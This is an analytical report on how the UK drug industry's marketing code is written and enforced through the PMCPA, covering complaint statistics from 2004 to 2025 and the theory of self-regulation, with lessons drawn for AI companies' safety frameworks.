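# What the enforcement record of UK drug-marketing self-regulation implies for AI companies' safety codes

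## How British drug companies police their own marketing

In the United Kingdom the drug industry writes, and for the most part enforces, the rules on how companies may promote prescription medicines. The rulebook, called the Code of Practice, belongs to a trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), whose members supply more than 80% of the branded medicines that the National Health Service (NHS) uses, according to the Code's current edition (ABPI, 2024). The ABPI agreed the first Code in October 1958 and has revised it regularly since. In 1993 it set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to run the complaints system. A state agency, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), administers the law on medicines advertising but leaves most complaints about companies covered by the Code to the PMCPA. In *Complaints,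 Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) compared the British system with Sweden's and called both "delegated" self-regulation, meaning that the state regulator has handed a significant part of its statutory job to a trade body.

Drug marketing needs rules because doctors don't take the medicines they prescribe or, in the NHS, pay for them, and they rarely have time to check a company's claims against the trial evidence. A company can win sales by overstating what a drug does, playing down its risks, or promoting it before it is licensed or for uses the regulator hasn't approved. It can also reward prescribers in ways that don't look like rewards. In November 2015 Napp Pharmaceuticals held an advisory board meeting in London for health professionals about Remsima, its version of the anti-inflammatory drug infliximab. Companies are allowed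 to hire doctors for advice, but according to a notice on the UK government's website (*Remsima (infliximab) Advisory Boards & PMCPA Case AUTH/2808/12/15* (2016)), the PMCPA's adjudicators found that this meeting was promotional and amounted to an inducement to prescribe or recommend the drug.

### Who writes the Code and who has to follow it

The 2024 Code has 31 clauses. Companies may not promote a medicine before it has a licence, give doctors personal gifts, or disguise promotion. They may not advertise prescription-only medicines to the public, except in vaccination and other campaigns that ministers approve. Their claims must be accurate and balanced, and they must be able to support them with evidence. They must also publish many of their payments to health professionals and patient groups. Some of these rules repeat UK law and others go beyond it.

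Clause 2 forbids anything that would "bring discredit upon, or reduce confidence in, the pharmaceutical industry", and adjudicators reserve it for conduct that deserves particular censure. The ABPI's examples are prejudicing patient safety, excessive hospitality, inducements to prescribe, promotion before a licence is granted, and failing to do enough to keep a promise made after an earlier ruling. The clause's wording is about the industry's reputation, although patient safety comes first among the examples.

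ABPI members can amend both the Code and the PMCPA's procedures by a simple majority of those voting at a general meeting. The ABPI must first ask for the views of the MHRA, the competition authority, the Serious Fraud Office and the professional bodies for doctors, pharmacists and nurses, but none of them has a veto.

Following the Code is a condition of ABPI membership. Other companies can sign up voluntarily and accept the PMCPA's jurisdiction. The 2024 edition gives their number as over sixty, but the ABPI said around 100 when it announced the consultation that led to that edition. The ABPI considers that the Code covers virtually every drug company operating in the UK. If someone complains about a company that has never signed up, the PMCPA invites the company to do so. If it refuses, the complainant has to go to the MHRA.

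Companies can also leave the scheme easily. The PMCPA (2026) acknowledged in an August consultation paper that a company can currently leave without any commitment on complaints still pending against it, and that in some cases the PMCPA has been unable to recover its costs from companies that did so. It proposed that companies that leave remain liable for any complaint it received before they gave notice, partly to deter them from leaving because they dislike a decision. The change still needs the agreement of the ABPI Board and a vote of ABPI members, and the PMCPA hopes to have new procedures in force in early 2027.

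### Who pays for the PMCPA and who appoints it

Legally, the PMCPA is a division of the ABPI. It has to finance itself, mainly through an annual levy on ABPI members and an administrative charge that a company pays for each matter it loses. The charges brought in a little over half of its income in 2025, according to its accounts. This funding gives the PMCPA no financial reason to go easy on companies, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that the industry has captured its regulator. However, the ABPI Board sets both the levy and the charges, subject to a vote of the members who pay them.

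Appointments are also only partly independent of the industry. Representatives of the PMCPA, its appeal body and the ABPI Board choose the PMCPA's chief executive and directors, in consultation with the MHRA. The chief executive reports to the ABPI's president on administration but not on decisions about complaints. Staff who used to work for a drug company may not handle cases about that company for at least three years. Much of this detail is recent. The ABPI and PMCPA commissioned a review of the system in 2022, and the PMCPA lists its operational independence first among the priorities that shaped the 2024 revision.

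Two bodies decide cases. The Code of Practice Panel, which hears complaints first, is made up of PMCPA staff, and the PMCPA can co-opt a few outsiders. The Code of Practice Appeal Board hears appeals, reviews reports on all cases and can add sanctions. It has an independent, legally qualified chair and places for eight other independent members (three doctors, two pharmacists, a nurse, a patients' representative and a lay member) and eight senior people from drug companies. Independent members must be in the majority whenever the Board considers a case.

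Company executives can never outvote the other members of the Appeal Board on a case, so the industry cannot dictate a verdict. But the ABPI Board appoints every member of the Appeal Board, although it consults the MHRA about the independents. ABPI members also write the code that the Appeal Board applies.

### What happens to a complaint

Anyone can complain, including anonymously. Complaints come from doctors, members of the public, current and former employees, and rival companies. A rival must first try to settle the dispute directly at senior level. The PMCPA also treats critical press reports as complaints. A company that reports itself pays half the usual charge.

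The PMCPA does not usually look for breaches itself. In the introduction to its procedures, it describes itself as "not an investigatory body" and its process as essentially adversarial. It can examine samples of advertising and meetings on its own initiative, which is known as active monitoring. If a company accepts a breach found this way, it gives the usual promise to stop but pays no charge, and the PMCPA publishes no case report. Alex Fell, the chief executive, nonetheless called the PMCPA a "largely reactive organisation" that wants to become more proactive (Fell (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years at the PMCPA*).

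Suppose a hospital pharmacist complains that a leaflet exaggerates what a drug can do. A member of the PMCPA's staff, acting as case preparation manager, decides whether the complaint shows a possible breach, and of which clauses. If it doesn't, the case ends, although the pharmacist can ask for an independent referee to review that decision. Otherwise the company has fifteen working days to reply. The case preparation manager then decides whether there is a case to answer. If the manager decides there isn't and the pharmacist disagrees, the Panel decides.

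The case preparation manager may not sit on the Panel for that case. Two members make a quorum, and the chair has a casting vote as well as an ordinary one, so on a Panel of two the chair decides if the two members disagree. The Panel works from the papers, and neither side appears in person. The pharmacist has to prove the complaint on the balance of probabilities, meaning that a breach is more likely than not.

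That burden may not matter much when the complaint is about an exaggerated leaflet, because the leaflet is the evidence. It is harder to meet when the complaint is about what sales representatives said to doctors, or why the company really held a meeting, because the company has nearly all the documents. The case preparation manager can partly make up for this by asking the company for relevant material, including the briefings it gave its representatives, and by seeking evidence from third parties.

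The PMCPA counts its decisions in three units. A case is a complaint against one company, a matter is one allegation within it, and a ruling is a decision on a single clause. A complaint about one leaflet might produce one case with three matters and eight rulings, so any figure for how often companies break the Code depends on which unit is used.

If the Panel finds a breach, the company has five working days to sign an undertaking or give notice of appeal. The managing director, or someone acting with the director's authority, promises in the undertaking that the company will stop the activity at once and take all possible steps to avoid a similar breach. Breaking an undertaking is itself a breach of the Code. The pharmacist can appeal against a ruling of no breach. Both sides may attend an appeal, present their arguments and answer questions, but they cannot add new allegations. A company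 that appeals against every breach ruling need not sign anything until the appeal is over. It can keep using the leaflet until then, unless the Panel orders it to suspend the material because the breach is serious or likely to endanger patients.

When the case ends, the PMCPA publishes a report on its website that names the company and the medicine but not the pharmacist, and the MHRA receives a copy. According to the PMCPA's annual report, cases from complaints received in 2024 took 52 weeks on average, long enough for many advertising campaigns to end.

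Since October 2024, a shorter route has also been available for cases where nobody disputes the central facts. The company accepts the breach, signs the undertaking and pays half the charge, and the Appeal Board cannot impose further sanctions. Only five of the complaints received in 2025 went this way, fewer than the PMCPA expected, and it now wants to widen the route. It also considered opening no case over an employee's personal social media post if the company got the post taken down within 48 hours. It decided against this for now, partly because it thought "the diminished threat of a published case" might lead to more bad posts. The PMCPA therefore appears to believe that publicity is much of what deters companies.

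### The sanctions

Roughly in order of severity, a company that breaks the Code can face:

1. An administrative charge for each matter it loses, at a higher rate if it appeals and loses again. The PMCPA describes these charges as a contribution to its costs and says that they "are not fines".
2. The undertaking and the published case report, which follow every breach ruling on a complaint.
3. An advertisement in the medical, pharmaceutical and nursing press, partly at the company's expense, if it has breached Clause 2.
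4. An order to recover material from the people who received it.
5. A corrective statement, whose wording and distribution the Appeal Board must approve.
6. A public reprimand.
7. An audit, in which PMCPA staff examine the company's procedures. The Appeal Board can then demand improvements and further audits, or make the company submit its promotional material for checking before use (pre-vetting) at its own cost.
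8. Suspension from the ABPI.
9. Expulsion from the ABPI.

The Appeal Board decides on recovery orders, corrective statements, reprimands and audits. The ABPI Board decides whether to suspend or expel a company, on the Appeal Board's recommendation. Under the 2024 rules, the ABPI Board must follow that recommendation unless the Appeal Board made an error or the penalty is "manifestly disproportionate", and any director whose company is involved in the case must withdraw. The ABPI suspended the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk in 2023, which by its own count was only the eighth sanction that serious in forty years.

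A company outside the ABPI cannot be expelled, but the ABPI Board can remove it from the list of companies that have accepted the Code and tell the MHRA that the PMCPA no longer takes responsibility for it. Even expulsion does not stop a company from selling its medicines, and none of the sanctions takes away its profit from the offending promotion. The more severe sanctions threaten a company's standing with its peers, doctors and the NHS.

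Breaking the advertising rules in the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 is a criminal offence, and the MHRA can enforce them. But according to the PMCPA's *How we fit with other regulatory bodies*, the MHRA steps in only where the public clearly needs protecting or the industry's self-regulation has failed.

### Why this matters for AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also written rules for themselves. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and on what it will do when a model reaches them. The company might promise to tighten security, add safeguards, or delay the model's release. The first frameworks appeared in 2023, so their track record is short, whereas the ABPI Code dates from 1958 and the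 PMCPA has been ruling on complaints since 1993. Medicines and AI models are very different products, but companies in both fields promise restraint that may put them at a disadvantage. A drug company that sticks to the evidence may lose sales to a rival that exaggerates, and an AI company that holds back a model may fall behind one that does not. The drug industry's case reports show what companies did when keeping their promises could lose them sales.

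## What theory says about when an industry code restrains its members

Following the ABPI Code can reduce a drug company's sales, and even expulsion wouldn't stop it from selling its medicines. Researchers have offered four main explanations for why companies might comply anyway: they would lose more than they gain by breaking the rules, the enforcer gets tougher with companies that don't cooperate, companies share a reputation that misconduct would damage, and they want to avoid stricter laws. The explanations overlap, but each suggests a different way a code can fail.

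### Weighing the gain against the penalty

*Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), by the economist Gary Becker, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. In this account, people break a rule if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, and it applies easily to a company deciding whether to print a misleading leaflet.

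Becker valued an offence at *p*U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)U(*Y*). Here *Y* is the income from the offence, *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and U is how much the offender values a given sum. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Let *G* be the extra profit from the breach, compared with staying within the rules. The company then does better to comply when

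*G* < *p* × *f*

Under a marketing code, *p* is the chance that someone notices the breach, complains and convinces the adjudicators. The total penalty *f* is the sum of formal penalties such as charges and audit costs, the monetary value of lost reputation, and the profit the company loses by having to stop the breach early.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a misleading leaflet would bring a company an extra £50,000 of profit a month for a year, so *G* is £600,000. A ruling against the company would cost it £50,000 in formal penalties and £700,000 in lost reputation. If the ruling came after three months, the company would also lose nine months of extra profit, or £450,000, which brings *f* to £1.2 million. It should then comply if it thinks the chance of such a ruling is above 50%. But if the ruling takes twelve months, about the PMCPA's average for complaints received in 2024, the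 campaign is over and there is no extra profit left to lose, so *f* falls to £750,000. The company should then comply only if it thinks the chance is above 80%.

Suppose the chance of a ruling is only 10%. With a twelve-month wait, the expected penalty is £75,000, and the company comes out £525,000 ahead on average by breaking the rules. The penalty would have to exceed £6 million to make breaking the rules unprofitable on average. Without the £700,000 of reputational damage, even a certain ruling wouldn't deter the company, whether it came after three months or twelve.

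Becker pointed out that catching offenders takes police and court time, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the policy that uses the fewest resources is therefore to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. A trade association can't easily impose heavy penalties, because its members vote on them and can leave. If it also does little to search for breaches, Becker's model implies that most of the deterrence has to come from companies' fear for their reputation.

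Critics object that companies don't behave like a single person calculating profit and loss. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on years of interviews and fieldwork by Braithwaite, a criminologist, in industries including drugs, coal mining and nursing homes. It describes a drug company that kept fairly high standards in a poor country that effectively didn't regulate medicines, and nursing homes that made expensive changes when inspectors asked, in places where nobody ever prosecuted. Executives whose companies had been through public scandals cared deeply about the bad publicity, although it had often done little damage to profits.

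A defender of Becker could reply that a guilty conscience is also a penalty, and add it to *f*. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that a theory stretched this far can explain any behaviour. If conscience is just another penalty, adding a bigger fine can only help. Ayres and Braithwaite think it can do harm, because people who see themselves as responsible resent an inspector treating them as crooks, and they stop trying. They cite a review of more than fifty psychological studies in which rewards, surveillance or deadlines often weakened people's own motivation. Much of the experimental work they describe was on children and college students, though, so it is weak evidence about companies. More directly, Braithwaite's web page, also titled *Responsive Regulation*, cites a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime as evidence for combining persuasion with punishment. All this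 shows that the inequality leaves out some of what motivates companies, but not that penalties don't matter.

### Starting gently and getting tougher

Ayres and Braithwaite borrowed a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. This was one official's impression, and later research is less favourable to companies. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, report that a review of 33 long-term studies found corporate offending to be common in most of them, although a few companies seemed to account for a disproportionate share of detected violations.

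If companies differ this much, an enforcer that is always harsh will alienate the willing ones, while evaders will take advantage of one that is always gentle. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose responsive regulation, in which the enforcer cooperates first, punishes companies that cheat, and forgives them when they reform.

Ayres and Braithwaite picture the enforcer's options as a pyramid. At the wide base is persuasion, which the enforcer uses most. If that fails, the enforcer sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The steps in between matter because an enforcer whose only penalty is drastic will rarely dare to use it. For example, a broadcasting regulator that can only take a station off the air cannot credibly threaten to do so over a minor offence. Escalating penalties also discourage stalling,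 because a company that can negotiate its way to compliance will otherwise put off the expense for as long as it can.

Ayres and Braithwaite add another pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules but the state approves them and steps in if the companies fail to enforce them. Ordinary state regulation is third, and state regulation with automatic punishment is at the top. An industry that abuses self-regulation should expect to lose it, which gives its trade association a reason to discipline members who misbehave.

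On paper, the ABPI's sanctions escalate in this way, with the MHRA behind them. In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, mild penalties are enough for most companies as long as they believe the enforcer would go further. Without that belief, small penalties may be worse than useless. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise the American workplace safety agency for "flea-bite fines", which annoyed companies enough to destroy cooperation but were too small to deter them.

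This is hard to test, because severe sanctions would be rare under both a very successful enforcer and a toothless one. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, described a group of Australian agencies that hardly ever used their enormous powers, but conceded that he could not tell from the data how effective they were. The treatment of repeat offenders is better evidence, because a company that keeps breaking the rules faces stiffer penalties each time if the pyramid works and the same ones if it doesn't.

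The most serious objection to cooperative enforcement is that the enforcer is easy to capture, meaning that it comes to serve the companies rather than the public. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions that favour cooperation also favour capture. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, which Braithwaite co-wrote, found that agencies prosecuted less when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same companies, and when many inspectors came from the industry. The two sides could have learned to trust each other, or the companies could have won the inspectors over. A body that polices one industry on behalf of its trade association runs the same risk. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to give public interest groups a role in enforcement. The PMCPA partly does this, since any outsider can start a case and read how it ended.

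The strategy also depends on both sides expecting to deal with each other again. A company has much less reason to cooperate if it plans to leave the scheme, or if it could earn more from a single breach than years of good relations are worth.

### One reputation for the whole industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every large chemical company. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most of the public didn't distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

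When companies share a reputation, each gains from the others' good behaviour whether or not it behaves well itself, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the rest. This free riding gets worse as an industry gets larger. A very big or well-known company may still make the effort, because it would bear so much of the damage from a scandal.

A code can make matters worse if nobody checks which companies deserve to belong. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from looking respectable, so they may be especially keen to join, which economists call adverse selection. Members can then adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts (moral hazard). King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. They found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part in Responsible Care,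 which at that time had no outside checks and had never expelled a member for failing to meet its requirements.

Adverse selection should matter less for the ABPI Code, since nearly every drug company in the UK has accepted it. The greater danger is that companies sign up and then don't fully comply. Two features of the scheme discourage this. The PMCPA names companies in its case reports, so outsiders can tell members apart. And misleading advertising, unlike most pollution, takes sales from competitors, who know the product well and have reason to complain. However, an industry protecting its reputation has most reason to act on misconduct that would embarrass it, and less reason to look for harm that nobody has noticed.

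Other scholars think the free-riding argument underrates social pressure. In their view, which King and Lenox set out before testing it, executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, codes can change what managers regard as normal, and meetings spread good practice that companies may want to copy anyway. The chemical association relied on this approach, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The argument is plausible for companies that fall behind through ignorance or neglect, but less convincing when good practice costs a company sales year after year, as honest drug promotion can.

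### Keeping legislation away

According to Jennifer Nash's chapter for the US National Academies, trade associations have tended to write environmental codes in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy. Politicians are also most likely to legislate in those industries, so a code may be a way to prevent legislation.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how companies use voluntary restraint to prevent a law. People who want a law have to organise and campaign for it, which is costly, so companies can head them off by giving them part of what they want. In a simplified version, suppose that a law would be worth 10 to the public and that campaigning for it would cost 4. If companies voluntarily offer restraint worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so the campaign is no longer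 worthwhile. The public is no worse off than if it had campaigned for the law, which would have left it with 10 minus 4, or 6.

That is a real argument for self-regulation, but it holds only while the threat of legislation lasts. If the campaigners leave and reviving the campaign would cost 9, companies need to offer only slightly more than 1. Effort under a code should therefore rise and fall with the likelihood of legislation. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in toxic chemical releases, which companies cut when the threat of regulation grew.

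This explanation has three weaknesses. Legislation threatens the industry as a whole, so each company would still prefer its rivals to make the sacrifices. Politicians can also read a code much more easily than they can observe what companies do, so an impressive document may satisfy them even if little changes. Finally, the explanation is too easy to apply in hindsight, since someone can nearly always find a political threat that came before a reform. A fair test has to establish when the threat rose and fell without using the code's own history as evidence.

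British drug marketing differs from the model because the law already exists. The industry stands to lose the MHRA's willingness to leave most complaints to the PMCPA. The ABPI Code has lasted since 1958, so if fear of the state explains it, that fear must have persisted or returned often enough to keep the system going.

### Five conditions to check against the record

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, lists what the more effective codes have in common. They have outside groups or a threat of government regulation to discipline members, clear and impartial checks on compliance (often by third parties), and a forum for changing the rules. Combined with the four explanations above, this suggests five conditions under which a code should restrain its members:

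1. Someone finds a large share of the breaches, and finds them before the company has made most of its profit. Complaints alone may be enough if rivals and employees can see the misconduct, but not if the evidence stays inside the company.
2. A company that gets caught loses more than it gained, after allowing for the chance that nobody would have caught it. Lost reputation counts, but only if there are signs that customers, investors or the company's own managers care.
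3. Penalties rise when a company offends again or breaks a promise to stop.
4. Leaving the scheme costs a company more than accepting its penalties.
5. Companies believe that the state will step in if the code fails. The best evidence is that it has done so before, or that companies changed their behaviour when it threatened to.

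## How often companies broke the code: the complaint statistics from 2004 to 2025

Between 2004 and 2021 the PMCPA found drug companies in breach of the ABPI Code in 1,139 cases, or about 1.2 a week. The figures behind that total are the best evidence on two of the five conditions, namely whether someone finds most breaches quickly and whether companies that get caught keep offending. They are easy to misread because they cover almost exclusively what people chose to complain about.

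### Counting the breaches

Most of the long-run figures come from two studies co-written by Shai Mulinari, a sociologist at Lund University in Sweden. The first, by Zetterqvist and colleagues, covered 2004 to 2012 and counted 933 complaints and 597 cases in which a company had broken the code. Two of the researchers separately collected the numbers from the PMCPA's annual and quarterly reports, then resolved any discrepancies. *Patterns of company misconduct, recidivism, and complaint resolution delays* (Mulinari, Pashley and Ozieranski, 2024) extended the series to 2021, by which time there had been 1,776 complaints. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Delayed rulings on drug company marketing code breaches ‘untenable’ for patient health*, these led to rulings in 1,797 cases, since some complaints concern several companies. The PMCPA found a breach in 63% of these cases, involving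 159 companies.

Most of the breaches concerned what companies said about their drugs. From 2004 to 2012 adjudicators found 1,950 breaches of individual clauses, and just over half were of the clause on information, claims and comparisons. Another 113 involved promoting a drug before it was licensed or in a way that didn't fit its licence. Some of these breaches could have harmed patients. Takeda, for example, claimed in an advertisement that there were no long-term cardiovascular concerns about its diabetes drug Actos. The advertisement didn't mention that the drug could bring on or worsen heart failure, or that patients with heart failure shouldn't take it.

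The number of breaches has closely followed the number of complaints. From 2004 to 2012 the PMCPA received about 104 complaints a year and found about 66 cases in breach. Combining the totals from the two studies with figures in the PMCPA's *2018 Annual Report* and *2021 Annual Report* gives about 67 complaints and 44 cases in breach a year for 2013 to 2017, and about 128 complaints and 80 cases in breach a year for 2018 to 2021. In all three periods there were roughly two cases in breach for every three complaints. The fall and later rise in breaches could therefore have happened without any change in companies' behaviour, if people had complained less and then more.

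The PMCPA's annual reports, up to *Annual Report 2025*, give more detail for recent years. Each year in the table is the year the PMCPA received the complaints.

| Year | Cases decided | Cases in breach | Share of matters in breach | Clause 2 cases | Average weeks to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 73 | 42 (58%) | 47% | 16 | 15.2 |
| 2018 | 120 | 60 (50%) | 28% | 13 | 26.4 |
| 2019 | 126 | 96 (76%) | 45% | 25 | 32.6 |
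| 2020 | 127 | 84 (66%) | 34% | 30 | 29.5 |
| 2021 | 119 | 82 (69%) | 31% | 23 | 38.4 |
| 2022 | 107 | 79 (74%) | 41% | 16 | 53.0 |
| 2023 | 130 | 85 (65%) | 42% | 14 | 60.4 |
| 2024 | 119 | 69 (58%) | 35% | 16 | 52.2 |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 72 of 100 | 54 (75%) | not yet known | 3 | 33.8 |

The breach rate fell from 74% for complaints received in 2022 to 65% for 2023 and 58% for 2024, but the fall may be over. By 29 May 2026, the PMCPA had completed 72 of the 100 cases from 2025 and found a breach in 75% of them. Early figures can mislead if the clearest cases finish first, but the early rate for 2024 was close to the final one. The PMCPA's *Annual Report 2024* gave outcomes for 64 of that year's cases, with a breach in 56%, and the final rate was 58%.

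Counting breaches by case or by matter can reverse a trend. Between 2020 and 2021 the share of cases in breach rose slightly while the share of matters in breach fell, probably because one case in 2021 added a large number of allegations.

### Serious and repeated breaches

Breaches of Clause 2, which covers conduct that discredits the industry, became much more common in 2019. In a press release about the later study, the University of Bath reported about 11 Clause 2 rulings a year from 2004 to 2018, then 25, 30 and 23 in the next three years. The university put the average at more than two a month, which is right for 2019 to 2021, but its figures for all 18 years average about one a month.

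The increase partly reflects the larger caseload. In 2020, 36% of the cases in breach involved Clause 2, compared with 38% in 2017. But the 2020 rulings involved 23 companies, so the problem wasn't confined to a few offenders.

Clause 2 cases have since fallen to between 14 and 16 a year. Only three of the first 72 completed cases from 2025 were Clause 2 cases, compared with 11 of 64 at about the same point a year earlier. The 2025 figure is probably the most encouraging number in the recent reports, but applying Clause 2 depends heavily on the adjudicators' judgement, and the adjudicators have changed. The PMCPA's long-serving director and deputy director both left in 2022, and it has recruited most of its current Panel since then.

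Most companies that broke the code did so repeatedly. Of the 159 companies in the later study, 96 broke it in at least two of the 18 years, and the other 63 in only one. Twenty companies broke it in at least half of the years, and ten of those in 14 or more. The PMCPA's annual lists show Clause 2 breaches by both AstraZeneca and Novo Nordisk among each year's complaints from 2020 to 2024.

Big companies sell more drugs and run more campaigns, so they would break the code more often than small ones even if they were just as careful. Neither study could adjust for this, because nobody has figures for how much each company promotes, so ranking companies by their breaches is unfair. Size is a weaker excuse for a company that breaks the code in 14 of 18 years, since large companies can also afford the best compliance departments.

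Broken undertakings are a better test because they show that a company did the specific thing it had promised not to do. Zetterqvist and colleagues found such breaches in 33 of the 597 cases from 2004 to 2012, or 5.5%. The PMCPA's *2020 Annual Report* and *Annual Report 2022 & 2023* together record 16 more among complaints from 2018 to 2022, when 401 cases were in breach. The true number is probably higher because the PMCPA depends on someone noticing that a company has broken its undertaking.

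Zetterqvist and colleagues treat both repeat offending and broken undertakings as signs that the system doesn't deter companies enough. The evidence is stronger for repeat offending. Companies seem mostly to stop the activity they were caught doing and then, in many cases, to break the code in some other way. An undertaking is supposed to prevent similar breaches too, but a new leaflet about a different drug may not count as similar.

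### Who complains

The PMCPA has hardly ever found breaches by looking for them. From 2004 to 2012 it opened two cases through active monitoring, one in 2004 and one in 2006. Between 2006 and 2012 it also questioned 25 advertisements, only one of them in 2009 and none after that, and settled each matter informally with the company. Routine scrutiny of advertising had been part of its job since 2005, under an agreement with the ABPI and the MHRA.

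In 2020 the PMCPA again reported checking a sample of advertisements and finding none worth taking up. In the same year, complaints and companies' own admissions led to 84 cases in breach. The PMCPA didn't publish the size of the sample, so outsiders can't tell whether ordinary advertising was clean, the sample was tiny, or the worst misconduct wasn't visible in advertisements.

Rival companies complain less than they used to, though they have good reason to complain. From 2004 to 2012 they made 243 complaints, about 27 a year and a quarter of the total. Since 2018 they have made between 2 and 13 a year. They may still be settling disputes in the private talks required before a complaint. Those talks can stop a misleading campaign faster than a formal case would, but they produce no case report, so doctors who saw the campaign never find out that it was misleading.

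Many cases now start with people whose identity the PMCPA can't confirm. Of the 119 cases that went ahead from 2024, 81 came from self-described health professionals whom the PMCPA hadn't verified. A few people also account for a large share of complaints. One person made 55 of the 148 complaints in 2020, more than a third of the total, and seven people made 62 of the 264 in 2024. Complaints were less concentrated in 2025, when the four most frequent complainants made 29 of 262.

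William Harbage, who then chaired the Appeal Board, wrote in the 2018 report that anonymous complaints had revealed some serious cases. But if the PMCPA can't contact a complainant, it can't ask for missing evidence, and the complainant can't appeal. In 2025 it received 65 complaints from people it couldn't contact and sent only 19 of them to the Panel.

Employees are the most likely to know about misconduct that leaves no public trace. In 2018 two employee complaints revealed that companies had failed to keep the prescribing information for their medicines up to date, possibly putting patients at risk. One of the employees supplied relevant information that a company had not disclosed to the PMCPA. The Panel thought the failings went back to at least 2014, and that neither the company's own audits nor warnings from its staff had fully corrected them. A rival or a doctor probably could not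 have uncovered this.

Complaints from current and former staff have nearly disappeared from the cases that go ahead. There were 23 in 2023, six in 2024 and two in 2025. Staff still made 13 complaints about drug companies in 2025, but the PMCPA rejected 11. Although it gives no separate reasons for these rejections, it most often rejects complaints because they lack evidence or fall outside the code. Staff may be sending weaker complaints than before, or the PMCPA may be applying a stricter standard, which would deprive it of its best source on hidden misconduct.

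The PMCPA is also testing a time limit on complaints. Since June 2025 it has refused, unless the circumstances are exceptional, complaints about material or activities that a company last used more than two years ago. The limit for social media is six months. The MHRA supported the change, which lets the PMCPA focus on current promotion. The PMCPA refused only three complaints for this reason in 2025, and it passed those on to the companies.

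An old advertisement usually does little further harm, so the policy makes sense for most complaints. It works less well for employees who wait until they have a new job to report what they saw. If the PMCPA doesn't treat their situation as exceptional, a company that hides its misconduct for two years will be safe from their complaints.

### Why the breach rate doesn't measure compliance

The PMCPA received 264 complaints in 2024. Of these, 69 weren't about drug companies. Such complaints are often about clinics, pharmacies or influencers that advertise prescription medicines to the public. Of the other 195, the PMCPA rejected 47 on first reading and dropped another 29 after hearing from the company. It decided the remaining 119 and found at least one breach in 69 of those.

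The breach rate is therefore 58% of decided cases, 35% of complaints about drug companies or 26% of all complaints. All three figures are correct, but none shows how often drug companies break the code. Calculating that would require the total number of leaflets, emails, sponsored meetings and sales visits, including those nobody complained about. The PMCPA has no such total because companies only have to send it their material when it asks.

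Even the number of complaints is hard to compare over time. Until 2024, the PMCPA's annual figures excluded most of the complaints that it rejected on first reading. This change in counting accounts for most of the apparent jump from 149 complaints in 2023 to 264 in 2024. The number of complaints that the PMCPA sent to a company for a reply rose only from 144 to 148.

The breach rate can also change when companies' behaviour doesn't. As an invented example, suppose companies commit 500 breaches a year, one in ten of which leads to a successful complaint, and the PMCPA also rules on 50 unfounded complaints. The first row of this table shows the result, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

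| What happens | Actual breaches | Cases in breach | Cases with no breach | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Companies commit half as many breaches | 250 | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| Half as many breaches lead to a complaint | 500 | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| The PMCPA screens out half of the unfounded complaints | 500 | 50 | 25 | 67% |

The second and third rows look the same to an outsider, although companies have reformed in one and have become harder to catch in the other. In the last row, companies look worse only because the PMCPA has become more selective.

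Something like the case in the last row may be happening now. The PMCPA took forward 61% of complaints about drug companies in 2024 and 52% in 2025, while the breach rate rose from 58% to a provisional 75%. Screening doesn't explain why the rate fell to 58% in 2024, because the PMCPA dropped more cases after hearing from the company that year than in 2023, which should have raised it. Companies may have behaved better in 2024, or complainants may have made weaker allegations.

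The rate can also fall while the number of cases in breach rises. Between 2017 and 2018, the rate fell from 58% to 50%, but cases in breach rose from 42 to 60.

Zetterqvist and colleagues argue that the statistics understate misconduct. People don't notice or report every breach, and some breaches are hard to prove. The MHRA deals with some illegal advertising itself, and a company can mislead doctors without breaking the code if the code is weak enough. Falling numbers don't necessarily mean better behaviour either. In Sweden, where companies have to submit copies of much of their advertising, breaches fell by 23% between 2004 and 2012, but the number of items submitted fell by 41%.

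In another respect, the usual figures make companies look worse than they are, because a case counts as a breach if the company loses on a single allegation, however many it wins. In the 2024 cases, companies won on 65% of the matters, and some of the breaches that reach the PMCPA are purely administrative. This doesn't offset the problem of undetected breaches, but the 58% figure shouldn't be read as the share of cases involving serious misconduct. Only 16 of the 119 cases (13%) involved a breach of Clause 2.

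### How long cases take

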